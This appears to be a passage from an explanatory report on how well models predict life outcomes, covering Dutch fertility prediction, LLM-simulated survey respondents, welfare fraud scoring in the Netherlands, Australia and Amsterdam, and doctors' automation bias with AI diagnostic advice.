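Government agencies work under different conditions, which could make their predictions more or less accurate. They often predict weeks or months ahead instead of six years, and they have records on far more people, but they usually know less about each person. They also have to apply a model built on past cases to people in a later year, when the old patterns may have changed. Cantrell and colleagues tested their models on children of the same age, and at the same time, as the children used to build them.

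### Births in the Netherlands

A few thousand families may be too few for a model to learn from, but a Dutch contest offered data on millions of people. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 in 2020 would have or adopt a child in the next three years. Some teams used official registers of the whole population, including about 5.9 million people in this age range, with records on income, work, education, housing and family ties going back to 1995. Others used a survey that also asked about health, values, relationships and plans for children, and that included 1,382 people whose outcomes were known.

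Simple accuracy is a poor measure here. Only 15% of the people in the registers had a child, so someone who always predicts "no child" is right 85% of the time. The organisers used the F1 score, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of people with a positive prediction who really had a child. Recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

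F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. In a typical group of 1,000 people from the registers, 150 have a child. The best register model picks out about 175 people, of whom 96 have a child and 79 don't. Its precision is 55% (96 of 175), its recall is 64% (96 of 150), and its F1 is 0.59. It classifies about 867 of the 1,000 people correctly, compared with 850 for always predicting that a person won't have a child.

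| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People used to build the models | about 4 million | 987 |
| Share who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Precision of the best model | 55% | 91% |
| Recall of the best model | 64% | 66% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| F1 of a baseline using age, sex, education, partner and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1 of a baseline using stated intentions only | not available | 0.64 |
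| F1 of predicting a child for everyone | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The last row, which follows from the birth rates, shows that the demographic baseline is very easy to beat. The baseline makes a positive prediction only when the probability is above 50%, which is rare for an event this uncommon, so it misses most parents. Several teams adjusted their threshold to get a better F1. The best models scored three times as high as this baseline, but that ratio overstates how well they predict.

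A baseline built on stated intentions is much harder to beat. A model that used only survey respondents' answers about whether and when they wanted a child scored 0.64, and just 38% of the survey entries beat it. When the researchers removed the questions about intentions from two strong models, their scores fell substantially, and the other variables did not make up for the loss. The registers contain 25 years of detailed records but do not show what people plan to do, and asking people about their plans costs very little by comparison.

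The scores of 0.59 and 0.76 are not directly comparable, because the share of people with a child was higher in the survey. Precision is harder to keep high when more people don't have a child, since false positives come from that group. Many respondents had dropped out of the survey before their outcome was recorded. The researchers recovered some of the missing outcomes from the registers, which lowered the birth rate in the survey's training data to 15%. The best survey model then scored 0.68. When they also removed some parents from the test group to match the registers' birth rate, it scored 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval (0.56 to 0.69) that includes the register model's 0.59. On the same group, however, the survey model had a smaller average squared error. So the small survey was at least as good as the registers and probably somewhat better.

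Training on more people would not have helped much either, because the register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 people. Two teams tried methods like those that Cantrell and colleagues had left out: a transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) trained on sequences of life events, and a language model given life histories as text. Both scored 0.57, slightly below conventional methods. The contest was in 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about the language models of late 2026.

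### A ceiling set by chance

Even complete knowledge of a couple's plans would not make births fully predictable, because conception is partly a matter of luck. Sivak and colleagues estimated how much this matters by simulating a population:

1. They gave each simulated person the age, partnership status and intentions of a real survey respondent.
2. Everyone with a partner and a wish for a child tried to conceive each month. Chance decided whether they succeeded and whether the pregnancy led to a birth, with probabilities that depended on age.
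3. A few people who did not want a child had one anyway because contraception failed.
4. The researchers fitted a model that knew everyone's age, partnership status and intentions, and calculated its F1 score.

Only those three facts and chance affected the simulated births, so the model's remaining errors came from chance. If contraceptive failure causes 1% of births, the highest possible score is about 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it causes 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned, these maximums fall to 0.86 and 0.88.

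These ceilings depend on strong assumptions. In the simulation, nobody changes their mind, and only people who have a partner at the start have a child. Real people separate, fall ill and lose jobs, and including these events would lower the ceilings. But medical data might predict some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as luck, which would raise them. Sivak and colleagues think the true limit is probably lower than their estimate.

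Even a rough ceiling is useful. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, point out that a large gap between the ceiling and the best current method is a reason to invest in better methods, while a small gap means further work will gain little. For births the gap is large, so luck in conception does not explain most of the failure. Either the data lack something important, or chance elsewhere in people's lives plays a large part.

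### From "not predicted" to "not predictable"

It is tempting to conclude from these contests that human lives are inherently unpredictable. That does not follow from the scores alone, because a model can fail for several reasons. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate them with a formula:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

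Suppose a large group of children have identical survey records, but half later have a grade average of 2.0 and half have 4.0. A model must give them all the same prediction. The best choice is 3.0, which still leaves an average squared error of 1.00, called the irreducible error. If the model predicts 2.8 instead, the average squared error rises to 1.04, and the extra 0.04 is learning error. Data on more children can reduce the learning error, but reducing the rest requires different information about each child.

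The researchers interviewed 40 families from the survey to find out what was missing from the records. Many of these families had children who had done much better or worse at school than the winning Challenge model predicted. The names below are pseudonyms.

- Bella had a happy childhood with married, working parents. Then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school and later dropped out. All this happened after the last survey round that the model could use.
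- Charles attended an online school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15, but he reported 1.75 for a term in which he studied in the basement and often played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.
- Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small. An elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents gave her an address near a better school. Her average was 3.75, compared with a prediction of 3.04. The survey had not recorded these relationships.
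- Hennessey told the survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option on the form. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The model predicted 2.71, and her average was 1.25.

Such stories are good evidence that the records left things out, but weaker evidence about causes, because the families knew the outcome and other children may have lost a parent without their grades suffering. As a precaution, the interviewer who led each conversation did not know the child's grades or the prediction.

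In the interviews, each child seemed to need a different question, such as one about a neighbour, a room in the house or a landlord who built a gym, and no short list emerged that would have fixed the model. Adding a question for every such circumstance would reduce the irreducible error but increase the learning error. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A model with thousands of such details about each child would have almost no similar children to learn from.

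"Irreducible" is therefore slightly misleading. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) argues that any claim that an outcome is unpredictable holds only for a given set of information. Someone who knew about the basement could have predicted Charles's grades better.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out two conditions that a contest must meet before anyone can call life outcomes unpredictable. The teams must try a wide enough range of methods, on enough data, to come close to the best possible model. The organisers must also rule out missing variables and badly measured outcomes as the cause of the low scores. The Challenge did well on the range of methods. But the teams had 12,942 variables and only 2,121 families to learn from, and the interviews confirmed that important facts were missing. The survey also concentrates on poorer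 families with less stable lives, and a lot changes at age 15.

Some outcomes are much easier to predict. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a model that predicted the hourly wages of Americans in their forties with an R² of 0.53 but did poorly on total income and on whether people had a job. Other researchers have predicted with high accuracy which students will drop out. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays that British children born in 1958 wrote at age 11 to predict their cognitive ability and later education. According to the paper, these predictions were close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. Lundberg and colleagues expect good predictions mainly when an earlier measurement of the same thing is available or the forecast covers a very short period.

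Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that predictions of life outcomes from the data usually available are likely to beat chance but remain inaccurate, especially for young and marginalised people. Whether outcomes are unpredictable or only unpredictable with the available data hardly matters to an office that has to decide immediately, but it matters a great deal to a government considering whether to collect more data about its citizens. The Dutch results suggest that such a government should first ask which facts are missing, because millions of additional records improved predictions less than one question about people's plans.

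These results don't show that a caseworker would predict better. The contests did not ask teachers or social workers to make predictions about the same families, and Meehl's comparisons give little reason to expect that they would have won. The formula from Lundberg and colleagues applies to people as well as to machines, since no caseworker could have foreseen the death of Bella's father either. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether a complex model is accurate enough for the decision, whether it beats a simple model or an expert, and whether the gain is worth the cost before they adopt it. Some risk scores in welfare offices would have failed these checks. An agency can also rely less on long-range prediction, for instance by offering legal help when a family receives an eviction notice instead of trying to identify the family six years earlier.

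### Language models that answer for people

Surveying people is slow and expensive, so some researchers now ask a language model to answer in their place. They typically give the model a description of a person, sometimes only age, sex, race and political views, and ask it to answer a questionnaire as that person would. If this works, a ministry could survey a thousand simulated citizens about a policy in an afternoon.

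*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported the most influential early result. The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans who resembled the national population in age, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their life story and views. The researchers then gave a language model the full transcript and told it to imitate that person. The participants and their simulated versions answered the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later the participants answered again, so that the researchers could see how consistent their answers were.

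The simulated versions gave the same answer as the person 69% of the time, while the participants matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, so the paper's abstract describes the simulations as 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Simulations given only a person's demographic details scored 0.71 on the same scale.

The 85% figure needs a baseline. Park and colleagues have since revised the paper, using the newer model Claude Opus 5.5 and giving some simulations the participants' answers to other survey questions along with the interview. The best version now matches a participant's answers 72.8% of the time, while participants match their own answers 79.5% of the time. Giving the most common answer to every question, with no information about the individual, is right 59.3% of the time. On the scale that produced the 85%, this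 baseline would score 75% and the best version scores 92%, about two thirds of the way from the baseline to the participants' own consistency. That is much better than any result in the contests on life outcomes.

The tasks are not equally hard, though, because a participant who tells the interviewer about a job, a church or a marriage has already revealed part of the answer to later questions. Park and colleagues removed duplicate questions but found that the interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The simulations also describe people as they were at the interview. If a war or a recession changes their opinions afterwards, the transcript will be out of date, as Bella's record was after her father's death.

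The simulations predicted what people do with real money only about as accurately as a simple average. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by an average of 0.27 to 0.29. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. The simulations' predictions did partly track who chose more and who chose less, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.57. Simulations based on interviews or survey answers were no more accurate than those based only on demographic details. The simulated players tended to maximise their earnings, like the people described in economics textbooks.

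### Errors that do not cancel out

Pollsters who use simulated people may need only the totals to be right, but errors about individuals cancel out only if they point in different directions. Because the simulated people all come from the same language model, they can share the same errors. Adding another thousand of them then makes the result look more precise without making it more accurate.

In 2025, Tianyi Peng and colleagues compared a panel of real Americans with simulated versions of the same people in 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and those of the simulated version averaged only about 0.2, and the simulated answers varied too little. Park and colleagues then looked for distortions of this kind in their own data:

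| Measure | Simulations given demographic details | Simulations given interviews and survey answers | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Typical size of effects in five experiments, relative to real participants | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

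Richer information about each person removed only roughly half of each of these distortions. A ministry that relied on the simulated answers would see a public more uniform than the real one and more neatly divided between left and right. It would tend to miss people with unusual combinations of views, such as a conservative who supports a particular welfare programme.

The experiments in the last row tested questions such as whether people blame someone more for harm that looks intentional. The 2024 version of the paper emphasised the 0.98 correlation between the sizes of the simulated and real effects. As with Google Flu Trends, a high correlation was weak evidence that the numbers were right. In one experiment the real effect was 0.33 on a standard scale and the simulated one was 2.97. The correlation also depended heavily on one experiment with a listed effect of 9.45, more than ten times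 the next largest. The correlation across the other four is about 0.75. In the revised version no real effect is larger than 0.90, and the correlation for the best simulations is 0.92.

Inflated effects can mislead researchers who use simulations to plan a study. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2, a researcher needs about 390 people in each of two groups. If a simulation inflates that effect 4.9 times, the researcher will plan for fewer than 20 people in each group and will probably miss the effect.

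*Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses simulated adults with different levels of skill to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, cites the 85% figure as background on what such simulations can do. Park and colleagues got that figure with two-hour interviews and standard survey questions. It is little evidence of how well a simulation built from other information would predict reactions to a new government strategy, and nobody has real answers to compare those predictions with.

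### Do simulated people narrow research?

Some objections would remain even if simulations improved. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. Simulated participants, one of the uses they discuss, are cheap, quick and always available, so researchers have a reason to choose questions that suit them. These are mostly questions that can be asked and answered in writing. Studies of how people behave in a room together, or of what they do but cannot explain, become expensive by comparison.

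Messeri and Crockett call one likely result the illusion of exploratory breadth, in which researchers believe they are testing every plausible idea when they are testing only those the tool can handle. They also describe an illusion of objectivity, in which researchers believe the tool has no point of view or represents everyone's, although its training data represent some people much better than others. They compare the outcome to a monoculture, a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but leaves every plant vulnerable to the same disease. The worry resembles the third step of the McNamara fallacy, in which people come to believe that what they don't measure is unimportant. A more accurate simulation could make the problem worse, because researchers would have less reason to talk to people.

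The argument was mostly theoretical when Messeri and Crockett published it, and there is still little direct evidence about simulated participants. The closest evidence comes from the natural sciences. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed about 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, while the range of topics studied shrank by about 4.6%. This is a correlation, and AI may have spread fastest in fields that were already crowded. The tests of simulated people show a similar selection on a small scale, because Park and colleagues could use only experiments that work in text form and have effects large enough to detect with about 1,000 people.

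One reply is that these tools can also widen research. Before Park and colleagues built their AI interviewer, a thousand two-hour interviews required a large team. The interviews followed a script that sociologists had written, began by asking participants to tell their life stories, and let them bring up what mattered to them. The method therefore depends on qualitative knowledge and gives researchers a reason to gather more of it. Cantrell and colleagues likewise used automation to study 484 outcomes instead of six, including some that researchers do not usually try to predict.

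Defenders can also point out that research on people was narrow long before AI. Psychologists have relied heavily on university students, and most surveys offer a fixed list of answers. If a simulation helps a researcher find a confusing question before it goes to real respondents, it does no harm. Park and colleagues themselves say that automated interviews do not replace qualitative work.

These replies are convincing when simulations supplement research with people, but an institution that pays for simulated respondents may no longer have the budget for real ones, and mistakes could then go unnoticed. To catch large errors in the simulation, the institution could also put each important new question to a few hundred randomly chosen people. A sample of 400 gives the share who agree to within about five percentage points. Before writing the questionnaire, the institution also needs open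 conversations with people who can tell it if it is asking the wrong question.

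## Welfare fraud scores in the Netherlands

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefit and ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. One count was about 26,000 parents, while Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports nearly 35,000, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

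The tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications to check, so people often call this an algorithm scandal. A high score could only have been a weak reason for suspicion, because models predict individual lives poorly. But the official inquiries also blamed the law, the officials who enforced it and the courts, and the failures of all three would have ruined families even without the model.

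### How the model chose applications

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare. About 583,000 households received this benefit when Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, reported on it in July 2020. Parents got the money in advance, based on their own estimates of their income and childcare hours, which an honest parent could easily get wrong. The tax authority settled the final amount later.

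In 2013 the tax authority developed a risk classification model for childcare and rent benefits. It worked in three steps:

1. Developers trained the model on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect.
2. The model gave a risk score to each new application and each change to an existing one.
3. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand, while most of the others went through automatically.

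Until 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Another was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which Dutch authorities use to identify people. An adult with a recently issued number has usually moved from abroad, so the model could still pick out many migrants without the nationality indicator.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens opened its investigation after a tip in April 2017 that the tax authority might be using data on dual nationality. It concluded in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory, and unnecessary because less intrusive options were available. The tax authority stopped using the model that July. In March 2021, its managers approved the privacy impact assessment that should have come before the model's use.

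Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that caseworkers who received a high-scoring application got no information about why it had scored so high. The score gave them a reason to look for something wrong but no indication of what it might be. A caseworker who knew that a recent citizen service number had raised the score could have given the score less weight.

This makes automation bias plausible, but nobody showed how much there was. To measure it, the tax authority would have had to mix randomly chosen applications in with the high-scoring ones, without telling caseworkers which were which, and compare how the caseworkers treated similar files. Even after several inquiries, the government lacked enough information about how selection by the model had affected people.

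### Harsh rules and ignored complaints

The model affected who got a manual check, but the tax authority's reading of the law determined how much a family had to repay for a mistake. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, if a year of childcare cost €12,000 and the state paid €10,000, a parent who could not document €500 of the remaining €2,000 had to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed the authority to consider the size of the shortfall.

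Officials targeted the best-known group of victims without using the model. From 2013, a special anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies that it suspected of helping parents to cheat, and the authority stopped the benefits of an agency's customers as a group. One case involved about 300 families who used an agency in Eindhoven. Officials assumed that roughly 80% of the parents in such groups were at fault and 20% were innocent. They made this crude prediction about individuals without software, and nobody had validated it. The authority also refused payment plans to parents it labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence, so debts that families might have paid off over years fell due at once.

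Parents complained for years. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. That August the National Ombudsman also recommended compensation. The authority took years to do so, and by then some families had lost their homes. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee concluded that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law.

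If the tax authority had picked applications at random but kept the all-or-nothing rule, it would have ruined different families, fewer of them migrants. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only what parents owed, it would still have discriminated against migrants by checking them more than other people, but a missing receipt would not have led to bankruptcy. Complaints were also the best available evidence of the model's mistakes, and an office that treats them as excuses from fraudsters loses that evidence.

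### Do officials defer to a score?

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how people in the Netherlands respond to official advice. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' jobs. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

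The 605 participants in the first experiment were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result and also varied the teachers' apparent ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more often when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. It would make human oversight of a fraud score much less useful, because reviewers would accept mistakes about some groups that they would reject about others.

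The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants, whose behaviour matters most here. They also showed no special deference to the algorithm, but they did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the then recent childcare scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but the effect in the second experiment could also have been a fluke, or civil servants may never have shown it. One experiment after the scandal is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

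Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments also tested for automation bias only by comparing advice from an algorithm with advice from an expert. Their finding of no automation bias therefore means that people did not trust the algorithm more than the expert. Civil servants could defer too much to both, and this comparison would not reveal it. Skitka's flight experiment had instead compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none.

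### When the scores were wrong in Pennsylvania

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how experienced staff respond to wrong scores in real cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the county's child welfare hotline, where call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child in the case will be the subject of another call or that the authorities will remove the child from home. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

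The fault caused some database searches to return zero when they should have found a record, such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare services. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

The screeners paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among cases that the tool would have labelled mandatory with correct data, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also often overrode the tool, investigating only 66% of the cases it labelled mandatory and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

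Screeners were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group, compared with 15% of the others, so the screeners' concerns were usually justified. When the displayed score was too high, there was no clear sign that screeners corrected it, except at the very top of the scale.

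The screeners could do this because they had heard the call and could open the same administrative records the tool used, where the entries it had read as zero were still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records. The tool showed only a score, with no reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of the tool's inputs might have revealed the fault, but might also have discouraged screeners from opening the original records. The researchers could not test which of these factors mattered, or whether newer staff would do as well.

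This is good evidence that officials don't always follow a computer, but it is less reassuring about fraud scores. Most of the harm in fraud detection comes from scores that are too high, and the screeners were worse at catching those mistakes. More than half of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory still led to an investigation. The screeners were also correcting wrong inputs, which anyone with the file could see. If a model has the right inputs but gives too much weight to nationality, the file shows no error.

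### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of the human checking that worked in Allegheny County. Between 2015 and 2019, to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings, the government divided each person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. For example, someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and correctly receive a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the other half. Their yearly income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned, they would appear to have been entitled to only $50 a fortnight, and the government would demand $6,500 for 13 fortnights in which they earned nothing.

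This method used only simple division, so overtrust does not require a complex model. Staff had previously asked employers for payroll records, but now recipients had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. Officials could have tested the average against payslips from old cases. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful. A federal court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully collected A$751 million from about 381,000 people, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

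### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam began designing its own welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the childcare scandal became a national crisis. The city later gave journalists the model and ran their tests on its data. The Pulitzer Center article, a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes what happened, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical details.

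When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to make this decision instead, so that investigators would check fewer people but find problems with a larger share of them. It also wanted the model to be fairer than its caseworkers, and expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

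The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see how much each one raised or lowered a score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

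People would still make every decision. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national register of government algorithms (the Algorithm Register), one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit. The city planned to use training and work instructions to counter automation bias, which the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight also address.

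The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. The city then reduced the number of variables and dropped age. In March 2022, before the city had any test results, the council still called for an end to the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It also argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

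The manager of the later pilot thought the council was too emotional about the benefit system ever to agree. But the council's second objection was about numbers, and the city's own figures broadly support it. Caseworkers flagged roughly 7% of people, and if more than half of those investigations found nothing, only about 3% had a problem that an investigation could find. A better appeals process would not have settled the matter either. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports research in which benefit recipients fundamentally rejected such systems, and a hypothetical right of appeal barely changed their view.

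### Four ways to count wrong flags

The city tested the first version in May 2022 on about a year of recent applications. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the results for people with and without Dutch nationality, which come to the following per 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 346 | 530 |
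| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Did not need investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Share of these whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By most of these measures, the model was biased against people without Dutch nationality, but its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the number of wrong flags per 1,000 applicants (the second row) because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

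That choice makes the model less fair by another measure. Suppose the city cuts the wrong flags for non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 per 1,000 and still correctly flags the same 353 people. Wrong flags then make up 28% of all flags for non-Dutch applicants and still 39.6% for Dutch applicants, so the gap grows from six percentage points to almost 12. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, an imperfect model cannot be equally fair by every measure, so someone has to decide which unfairness matters most.

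To correct the bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to people with a Western nationality among those whose applications had needed investigation, and less to the others in that group. They did the reverse among people whose applications had been fine. The model therefore learned from data in which problems were less closely tied to nationality. In tests, the difference in wrong flags between the nationality groups almost disappeared. The gap in wrong flags as a share of all flags grew, as expected from the arithmetic. The model's existing bias against full-time parents, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew.

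The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do. They were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch people more often. The corrected model appeared fairer than the caseworkers and was 20% more accurate in internal tests.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and a flagged application was hardly more likely to deserve investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch people more often than others, the reverse of the first version's bias.

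The model probably flagged too many people because the city had trained it on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labeled "investigation-worthy". Suppose that half of the training cases needed investigation but only 7% of incoming applications do, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. For incoming applications, those odds are multiplied by 7/93, which gives about 0.096. The model would then send people to investigators when the chance of a problem was roughly 9%. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

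The change in bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for part of it. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. The comparison with caseworkers was also weak. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old selection process during the pilot, so the city could not see whom the caseworkers would have flagged. Pulitzer Center, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

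The project team wanted another year or so to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later said that a model with so much bias would have been very hard to justify. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Stopping was reasonable because the model had failed at its main task as well as on fairness. The city had set its goals in advance, measured the results and acted on them within months, while the Dutch tax authority kept its model for seven years. But elected councillors learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, too late to debate whether the city should score applicants at all. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists the advantages the city expected, including that the model selects applications better than staff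 do, so another city that consulted it could easily conclude that Smart Check had worked.

The city also went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a model applies the same mistake to every applicant in the city, while caseworkers' mistakes vary, but that doesn't justify leaving the caseworkers' mistakes uncorrected.

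Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council, describes two kinds of checks. A second person already checks every decision on an application, and the city planned a trial in which investigators would check some randomly chosen people along with those who had aroused suspicion. If investigators find as many problems in the random group as among the people caseworkers picked, the caseworkers' suspicions do little to identify problems. Random checks also uncover problems among people nobody suspected. Past investigations could not reveal these cases, which any future model would need to learn from. The drawback is that some people who have given no cause for suspicion would be investigated.

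## Doctors who follow wrong AI diagnoses

Medical researchers have measured overtrust more directly than anyone has with fraud scores. A biopsy or a later illness often shows whether a doctor was right, while a welfare office may never learn which applicants it was wrong to investigate. Researchers can also assign doctors or patients to AI at random, or give doctors deliberately wrong advice about invented patients. In some of their experiments, doctors gave up correct diagnoses because of an AI's mistake. Yet in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found more cancers than those who did not.

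### Planted errors in written cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. For each case, they could choose to look at a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, along with conventional references.

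The researchers randomly divided the doctors into two groups of 22. One group received ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of them. Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. NEJM Clinician describes the planted errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

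Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the partly wrong advice scored 73.3%, a raw gap of 11.6 percentage points. The trial's main result is an adjusted gap of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), which comes from a statistical model that allows for other influences on the scores. With only 22 doctors in a group, chance can easily put more of the stronger ones on one side. For example, if the group with the wrong advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the other on the same advice, but actually scored 11.6 points lower, the estimated effect of the errors is 14.0 points. The raw gap lies well inside the confidence interval, so the choice between the two figures matters little.

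Both figures understate the effect on the cases with errors, because they average over all six cases. On the simpler measure of whether the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right, the first group scored 90.5% and the second 76.1%, a raw gap of 14.4 points. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with unaltered advice, the gap on the other three would have been twice as large, at 28.8 points. Doctors would then have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. They were still right in most of these cases partly because some of them never looked at the recommendation.

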